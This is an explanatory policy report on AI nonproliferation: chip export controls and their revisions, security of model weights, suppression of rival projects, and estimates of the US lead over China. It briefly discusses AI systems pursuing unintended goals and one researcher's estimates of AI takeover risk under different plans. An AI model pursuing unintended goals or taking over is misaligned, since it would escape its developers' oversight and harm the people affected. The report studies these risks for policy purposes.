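# Nonproliferation of advanced AI: export controls, information security and the suppression of rival projects

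## What nonproliferation means for AI, and how far it can go

Nonproliferation of advanced AI is the attempt to keep the most capable AI systems from spreading to more states, companies or groups. The word comes from nuclear policy, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most of the world's states not to acquire nuclear weapons. A nonproliferation regime for AI is the set of rules and actions that serve this aim, and it can be limited or extensive. A cautious government might only refuse to sell a rival the chips that advanced AI depends on, or it might also guard its own laboratories against the rival's spies. The most extreme regime tries to ensure that the rival has no advanced AI project at all, by treaty, sabotage or force. Much of the literature is American and treats China as the rival, though the mechanics depend little on which state runs the regime.

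### What goes into a frontier model, and what comes out

The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list the technical inputs to these systems as data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, all of which depend on skilled people. Data is the text, code and images from which the system learns. Algorithms specify the model's structure and how it is trained. Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers connect by the thousand in large data centres. During training, the chips process the data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training uses more compute than any other stage of development. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and chips to run it can run as many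 copies of the model as the chips allow, without paying to train it again.

A government can keep chips from a rival much more easily than data, algorithms or weights. Those three are information, so one party can use them without depriving another, and copies cost almost nothing and can cross a border over a network. A chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips use so much power that outsiders can detect them, and that officials can count chips and measure their performance. They also point out that a few companies dominate the key steps of production, including design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. A state with influence over those companies can affect who gets chips, but nobody has comparable control over ideas.

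Algorithmic ideas are hard to control when they can be found with little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were found with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But he gives two reasons why some control may still be possible. Many methods that work in small trials fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wants to be sure of a method needs far more chips. And the people able to push the frontier probably number only in the tens of thousands.

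Weights are a partial exception among the intangible goods because a single company holds them at first. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a de facto licensing regime in which American officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom. He sees China moving the same way with its own best models. Such controls restrict the owner before a copy of the weights leaves the company, since officials cannot recall the file once an outsider has it.

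### Export controls, infosecurity and full suppression

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending an item, software or technology to certain places or people. Infosecurity protects model weights and research secrets from theft and leaks. Both aim at a lead, which is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Full suppression means preventing rivals from running a frontier project at all, so that the leader has no followers.

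| | Export controls | Infosecurity | Full suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regime denies | AI chips and the equipment to make them | Stolen copies of weights and unpublished methods | The frontier project itself |
| To whom | Listed countries and companies | Any outsider, foreign spy services above all | Every rival; under an agreed halt, everybody |
| By what means | Licences, customs enforcement, pressure on suppliers | Guarded networks and buildings, vetted staff | Treaty and inspection, or threats, sabotage and force |
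| Must the rival consent? | No, but other supplier countries must go along | No, but the leader's own companies must go along | Yes for a treaty, no for sabotage and force |
| What success looks like | The rival trains with less compute and stays behind | The rival has to discover for itself what the leader knows | No rival frontier project exists |

Suppose a rival laboratory has good researchers, the help of a spy service and a tenth of the leader's compute. The leader also has algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that make each of its chips worth ten of the rival's. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the leader has 10 × 10 = 100 times as much as the rival. These numbers are invented, but the advantage in methods is in line with *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought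 that the American advantage in algorithms might within a few years equal a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger.

Export controls stop the laboratory from buying the chips it lacks. It keeps training models with the chips it has, those its own country can make, and any the leader chooses to sell. The controls can be partial. For example, the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Export controls don't hinder the spies, however. If they steal the leader's methods, the factor of 100 falls to 10. If they steal the weights, the laboratory has the leader's current model without having to train it, but with a tenth of the chips it can run only about a tenth as many copies.

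The multiplication is slightly too simple. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Scher cites, found that the benefit of several important methods depends on the scale of the training run. A laboratory short of chips may therefore gain less from a stolen method than the calculation suggests, and to that extent export controls also make theft less valuable.

Information security keeps the factor near 100 by forcing the laboratory to rediscover the leader's methods, although it can still read published papers, hire people away and download any model whose weights are public. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in his series, Aschenbrenner argues that the methods need the strongest protection years before the weights do, because companies are already working out the methods behind the weights that would matter most, which do not exist yet. He considers protecting these methods more important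 than the chip controls. This ranking depends on his forecast that a few breakthroughs will be worth more than a cluster ten or a hundred times larger, so a government that doubts the forecast has less reason to put the methods first.

Some critics doubt that stolen methods would help anyone who lacks the tacit know-how to apply them. *Situational Awareness* argues that laboratories already training large models have this know-how, and that the recipe they would still need could be explained in an hour's phone call. The good researchers in the example therefore matter. A state with an excellent spy service but no such researchers would gain little from the recipe and much more from the weights.

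Under full suppression, the rival laboratory has no frontier project for spies to help. One way to achieve this is by an agreement under which the leader stops too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would delay AI that far surpasses people until someone can build it safely. On Scher's later reading of the draft, developers could keep serving their existing models but could not do research towards more capable ones. The draft bans this research because data and algorithms would keep improving if only chips were limited. The rival laboratory would therefore keep its staff and some chips for permitted work under inspection, and its spy service would presumably turn to checking whether the other signatories comply.

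A state can also try to suppress rival projects without their consent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. In a US National Project, the American government races ahead and then establishes unilateral control over AI development everywhere. Rival laboratories would close or submit while the leader's carried on. In a Threat of Sabotage, better known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states slow one another down by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far. Laboratories survive, but none can safely approach the frontier. Barnett and Scher consider both courses unacceptably dangerous and favour the agreed halt. The US government does not favour a halt. In November 2026, VOA reported, President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

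### What different authors mean by the word

Writers on AI policy apply "nonproliferation" to different parts of this range. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use it only for measures against terrorists and other rogue actors. As the policy researcher Helen Toner describes their scheme in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of models that could do great harm, and technical safeguards would make the models less useful to attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* deals with rival great powers separately, through a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

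Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty fanciful, because any party that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that the United States and its allies first build a lead of perhaps two years through secure laboratories and domestic data centres. Once China and other adversaries can see that they will lose, the allies would offer them a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference if they accept nonproliferation and safety rules. In the terms of the table, he wants infosecurity and chip controls now and later a form of suppression that the rival has little choice but to accept. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the clearest rationale for very strict export controls to his writing. These controls would cover large computing clusters and weights as well as chips, so that America and trusted partners keep physical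 control of the means to build advanced AI.

Some writers use "nonproliferation" to refer to chip policy. CyberScoop wrote that the United States banned exports of high-end chips to China in October 2022 to "prevent proliferation of advanced AI models to China". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a treaty that would build on those controls to create a "non-proliferation regime for advanced chips". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan instead use the word to mean restricting who may use dangerous capabilities, and they regard chip controls as a modest and ordinary step to protect a lead. They argue that to enforce nonproliferation seriously, governments would have to license model releases and restrict both open-weight models, whose weights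 anyone can download, and paid access to capable closed models.

These differences make it hard to judge whether a regime is working. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the American chip controls. Hostility to China was one of the few things politicians could agree on, so a policy that would hurt China could win support before anyone had settled how to tell if it was succeeding. She has found advocates of nonproliferation similarly vague. In public, many seem to propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists for ever. When pressed, they turn out to be at least as worried about losing control of the AI itself, and to want something much more limited, such as delaying open releases by a year or two and stopping China from stealing American models.

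### Rival states and small groups

A measure that holds back a rival state may do nothing about a terrorist cell, and vice versa. Toner explains this by distinguishing frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Against a rival state, the regime has to affect who can build the best system of the day, and building that system keeps getting more expensive. Against terrorists, it has to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and the cost of reproducing that ability falls steeply once a developer has achieved it. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Export controls therefore have a fair chance of holding back a rival laboratory, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips to compete at the frontier, but no chance of stopping a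 few people with eight chips in a basement.

Kapoor and Narayanan hold that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, whereas Sastry and colleagues base their whole case on governments' ability to withhold chips. These views are partly compatible, because chips are a bottleneck for anyone training the next frontier model but hardly one for a group satisfied with older capabilities, especially if it can download a model that someone else has trained. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They think a capable adversary, including a state, can also match the frontier in months, and if they are right, a lead over a rival state is short too.

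Ordinary security may keep criminals away from a set of weights and still not stop a professional spy service. Barnett and Scher point out that a Threat of Sabotage requires this kind of partial security, with the main projects secure enough that small groups cannot steal from them but exposed enough that rival states can watch and sabotage them. Similarly, a model that refuses to help with an attack may stop an amateur, but a rival laboratory can train its own model without the refusals.

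Some states fall between the two cases. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea and Iran might steal the weights of a very powerful system and use it to develop weapons. Neither would need to be near the frontier in its own research to do this. Information security is the main defense against such a state, and chip controls matter mainly because they limit how many copies of the stolen system it can run.

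The distinction also affects diplomacy, because a rival state can be a partner against small groups. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead over China in AI, while announcing that the two governments would set up a protocol against the misuse of the most powerful models, as AsiaOne reported in *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He told CNBC that the purpose was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought such an exchange would probably involve theft of intellectual property. If it did, the United States would lose part of its lead over China by cooperating against small groups.

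## Deciding how long a lead is needed, and measuring the one that exists

Whether the United States can spare part of its lead over China depends on how long the lead is and what the government wants to use it for. A lead can give developers time to make AI safe, give everyone else time to prepare defences, or strengthen the leader's position in negotiations. A few months might be enough for one of these purposes but too short for another.

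### What a lead is for

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that a close race is bad for safety. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A company that is well ahead can slow down to study its models and still finish first.

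But time spent this way reduces the lead. If a laboratory with a six-month lead stops for six months, its rival catches up. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that a pause that fails to reduce the danger can leave the world worse off. The leader may have used up its lead and its political support, and the world may have more computing power by then, which would make later progress faster and more dangerous.

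Defence uses up less of the lead, because developers can carry on with their own work while others repair their systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected partners. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But the fixes still have to reach users. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. A lead of a few months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but hospitals and power companies often take much longer to replace old software.

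A government that wants bargaining power has to keep its lead, because a rival has little reason to make concessions to a leader it is about to catch. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety will go best while America has a large advantage, and Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a share of the benefits also starts from a lead of about two years. The lead also has to hold in the AI that each country actually uses. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers care more about cheap, widely used AI and robotics than about reaching human-level AI first. If American forces took seven months longer than Chinese forces to put a new model into service, a seven-month lead in the laboratory would give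 them no advantage in the field.

### How much time different plans assume

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), sets out how much time might be available for work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The plans are ordered by the political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of safety work while AI advances slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, and it tries to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky". Plan D has no stated lead time, and a small team inside a company does what it can with a little compute. In Plan E, hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort.

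Greenblatt puts the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the plans differ in political will as well as in the time available, so a government can't use them to calculate how much an extra year would reduce the risk. He thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most.

The ten years in Plan A differ from an ordinary lead because the rival has to slow down too. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed proposal also called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the proposal's central element. Barnett and Scher think even ten years might be too short, since it could take decades of research before anyone can be confident that progress can safely resume.

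Anthropic's target falls within Plan B. It believes America and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. China would then get the abilities of a 2028 American model in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this is possible but does not forecast it, and it has a commercial interest in the measures it recommends because it competes with the Chinese laboratories. It estimates that the present lead is "at least several months", and Chan's estimate of "several months or more" is no more precise.

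### Measuring the gap

Barnett and Scher list measuring the American lead among their open research questions. Most published figures measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. A planner wants to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best model. The two measures agree if both sides advance steadily, but they can diverge after a sudden jump. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that a closed model had reached this level only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and the follower might need much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

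Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capabilities index. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model and found the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The two dates were on average seven months apart, in data running to about the end of 2025. The longest gap, 14 months, came early on, because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024.

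Epoch AI found that open-weight models of any nationality lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, so two of those six months depend on the statistical criterion. Open models were on average 8 points behind, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that rate would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

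A company's lead over its domestic competitors can be much shorter than its country's lead over other countries. In Epoch's May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 156. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, OpenAI was two to three months ahead of Google and Anthropic, and the margins of error are wide enough that it may not have been ahead at all. If OpenAI stopped for seven months to work on safety, it would probably lose first place to another American company long before China caught up. To use a national lead for safety work, a government would have to make all its leading companies slow down together.

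Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, similarly suggests that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Private tests should therefore carry more weight in judging how a rival's model would cope with new problems.

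#### Cyber abilities and Kimi K3

An average over many subjects may hide how soon small groups can get a particular dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports two kinds of test of models' ability to attack computer systems. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. The second kind of test used simulated company networks. On one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

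AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results may slightly understate what those models can do. The follower also has a price advantage. AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with, and a full run cost about $85 on either Claude model but an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make nearly twice as many attempts with the open model.

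In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the leader can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the follower can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and AISI cautions that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

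Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early test. A week after its release in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment, CAISI (2026). On ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded six and seven times.

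The assessment does not give the lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the results as consistent with AISI's earlier range. They are also compatible with a longer lag, because the testers compared Kimi K3 with the newest American models and did not look for the older model it matched. The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

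The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that they therefore did not compare Kimi K3 with the versions customers ordinarily get. Testing without the safeguards is right for a government that wants to know what each country's laboratories can do. It overstates the gap for someone worried about criminals, because the public versions of the American models refuse some requests and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

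More recent figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which was GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months on its cyber index. A month earlier it had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's range was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026, and Clark concluded that the gap was shrinking. But the average lag on Epoch's general index rose slightly, from three months up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

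#### Help from the leader and hidden models

Some of the followers in these comparisons may have benefited from the leader's models. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chan accepts that this happens but thinks it explains only part of their progress. If American companies could prevent it, the lag would presumably grow, though the published figures don't show by how much. Distillation might also produce models that do well on familiar tasks and badly on harder ones. The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weakness on exploits as support for the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's technology, although a shortage of compute could also explain the weakness.

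Unreleased models are another source of error. Epoch can only score models with enough public test results, and leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models, so the American lead may be longer than it looks. Governments can also change who has access to a model after its release. In June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski report, the US Commerce Department required licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company disabled them for everyone. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If they continue, the best open-weight model will become a poorer guide to how capable China's best models are, and the American lead may be shorter than it appears from open-weight models.

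### From a compute advantage to a lead in months

A government that controls chips can influence the ratio between its own compute and the rival's more directly than it can influence the lead. A simple model connects the two. Suppose the leader has R times the rival's compute, both know the same algorithms, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g each year. To match what the leader has today, the rival must increase its effective compute R-fold. After t years it has grown by a factor of g multiplied by itself t times, or g^t, so the rival catches up when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives:

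lead in years = ln R / ln g

If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g is 5 × 3 = 15. The table also shows results for g = 30. These growth rates are illustrative assumptions, and the rough arithmetic is this report's own.

| Lead | Compute advantage needed if g = 15 | Compute advantage needed if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
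| 7 months | 4.9 times | 7.3 times |
| 12 months | 15 times | 30 times |
| 24 months | 225 times | 900 times |
| 36 months | 3,375 times | 27,000 times |

Each extra year multiplies the required advantage by g. Under these assumptions, a government that wants three years, the top of Plan B's range, would need thousands of times the rival's compute. For Plan A's ten years, it would need about 580 billion times the rival's compute when g is 15, so a period that long has to come from an agreement or some other way of stopping the rival.

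Anthropic cites a study which estimates that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. That advantage gives a lead of about 11 months if g is 15, or about eight and a half if g is 30. Both are below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. A 24-month lead when g is 15 requires a total advantage of 15², or 225, so the leader would also need algorithms about 20 times as efficient as the rival's. Anthropic's partial answer is that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. But the leader then has to keep those algorithms secret. In the earlier example of a laboratory with a tenth of the compute and methods a tenth as good, the leader's total advantage of 100 gives a lead of about 20 months when g is 15. If spies steal the methods, the lead falls to about 10 months.

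The formula leaves out several other factors. It assumes that the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's, but a rival who can't get more chips falls further behind every year. It also treats each country as a single project. Suppose the leader's 11-fold advantage is split equally among four companies, while the rival puts all its compute into one laboratory. Each company then has only 2.75 times the laboratory's compute, and a lead of about four and a half months. The lead in months also doesn't reflect how many copies of a system each side can run. Even after the rival has an equally good system, the leader can run perhaps 11 times as many copies.

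Faster progress shortens the lead in months even if the compute ratio stays the same. Doubling g from 15 to 30 cuts the lead by about a fifth, and g could rise much further if AI systems take over more of the research. A shorter lead would hurt defenders who need a fixed number of months to replace old software. It might matter less for safety research if, as in Plan C, AI systems do most of that work and it speeds up along with everything else.

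## Cutting rivals off from AI chips

A government can widen its compute advantage over a rival by building more data centres or by keeping AI chips from the rival. The United States has tried to keep such chips from China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export controls and has revised them several times, often because buyers and sellers had found a lawful way around the previous version.

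### The parts of a chip control

The rules need a way to tell a powerful chip from an ordinary one. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula: twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. The factor of two is there because each such operation combines a multiplication and an addition. An Nvidia H100 performs about 494.75 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, so

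TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the result is the same. Nvidia sometimes advertises double these speeds by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The rules use the speeds without this shortcut.

Since October 2023, exporting any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more to restricted destinations has required a licence. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Manufacturers could try to avoid the threshold by selling several small chips in place of a large one, so the rules also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92.

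TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which left a gap in the export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, roughly 15% of the H100's, but gave it faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much better at serving users than its TPP suggests.

The second part of a control is the list of destinations. Its core is Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea among them. Other countries are listed because chips might pass through them to China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries on the list since November 2026, up from about 40.

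If export controls only listed countries, a Chinese company could evade them by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and buying chips there. BIS therefore also considers where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this test dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied because the rollback of a later rule had left companies unsure.

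Ownership is harder to deal with on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, which names companies one by one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026 its rule extending the list's restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* includes an extension of the suspension among recent official notices. The headquarters test still covers advanced chips sold to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but a blacklisted company based in, say, Singapore could buy through an unlisted affiliate.

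The rules also have to cover goods made abroad. A factory in Taiwan makes the H100, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss most of the trade. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule still applies to advanced chips worldwide. Few other states are important enough to the supply chain to expect foreign factories to obey such a claim, so the rest would need the supplier countries to pass similar rules themselves.

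Finally, officials need a policy for deciding licence applications. They refuse nearly all under a presumption of denial, weigh each one under case-by-case review, and grant most under a presumption of approval. Legal 500 reports that the United Arab Emirates has had a presumption of approval since July 2026. Changing the policy can open or close a market even if the threshold and the list of countries stay the same.

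### What each revision repaired

The first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were as fast at arithmetic as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

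The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the main changes: BIS replaced connection speed with performance density as a criterion, extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from shipping chips through third countries, and required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips that fell just short of the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

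By this time chips were also going to countries where nobody needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS issued as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for the whole world and divided it into three groups. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets them out:

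- The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited numbers of chips.
- For China and the other arms-embargoed countries, officials would presume denial.
- Every other country would get a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double it by giving security commitments to the American government.

Under an exception for small buyers, a single recipient could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

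These caps would have limited how much computing power a country like Malaysia could rent out to Chinese customers, whoever owned the data centres. But chipmakers and several partner governments protested, and in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the warnings that BIS published in its place. BIS told companies supplying chips to data centres that if a data centre trained models for Chinese customers, they should treat this as a sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The legal position of ordinary commercial rental remained uncertain for another eighteen months.

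Meanwhile the administration relaxed its restrictions on direct sales. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, but in July it said it would grant them, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

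The Federal Register text lists several conditions the exporter must meet. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The sales may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Chinese buyers must screen their customers so that blacklisted parties can't use the chips remotely, and each shipment must pass tests in the United States before it leaves. The volume limit is generous for a popular chip. If American customers took 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau.

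### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Remote access is the use of chips in another country over a network, without importing them. A BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China or another restricted country. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit.

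| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Policy on direct sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of denial |

Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 700 H100s from a large data centre in Malaysia. These total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the new limit. If it rents 400 from each of two centres that share workloads over a network, the rule counts them together, and the total of 12.7 million requires a licence. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covers cases in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. On that reading, a centre with 600 H100s would need a licence to rent 400 of them to the laboratory, even though 400 is well below the new limit.

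The limit still allows serious work. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match H100s in arithmetic speed. A cluster of 757 H100s could supply those hours in about five months. Based on Barnett's estimate for earlier models, many experiments on algorithms need only a handful of chips. The rule is therefore aimed at large training runs and serving many users, and a laboratory can still do most kinds of small-scale research on rented chips.

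#### Who has to check, and who is exempt

The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, then under the rule the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. Previously, a supplier who asked no questions could claim ignorance. A data centre operator also needs permission if it starts serving restricted customers above the limit after the chips have arrived, even if it had no part in importing them.

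Operators that were already providing large amounts of compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, those without one face "future export restrictions", which threaten their supply of new chips. Legal 500 points out that the rule does not explain how BIS will judge applications or what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer.

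The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. They are still subject to the 12-million limit, whose only general exception is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. That exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

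The rule restricts exported chips, such as those in data centres in Johor, but not chips in data centres inside the United States. According to National Law Review, it therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting compute in America. American officials can monitor such rentals more easily than rentals abroad, and a later law could end them.

#### Legal doubts and first reactions

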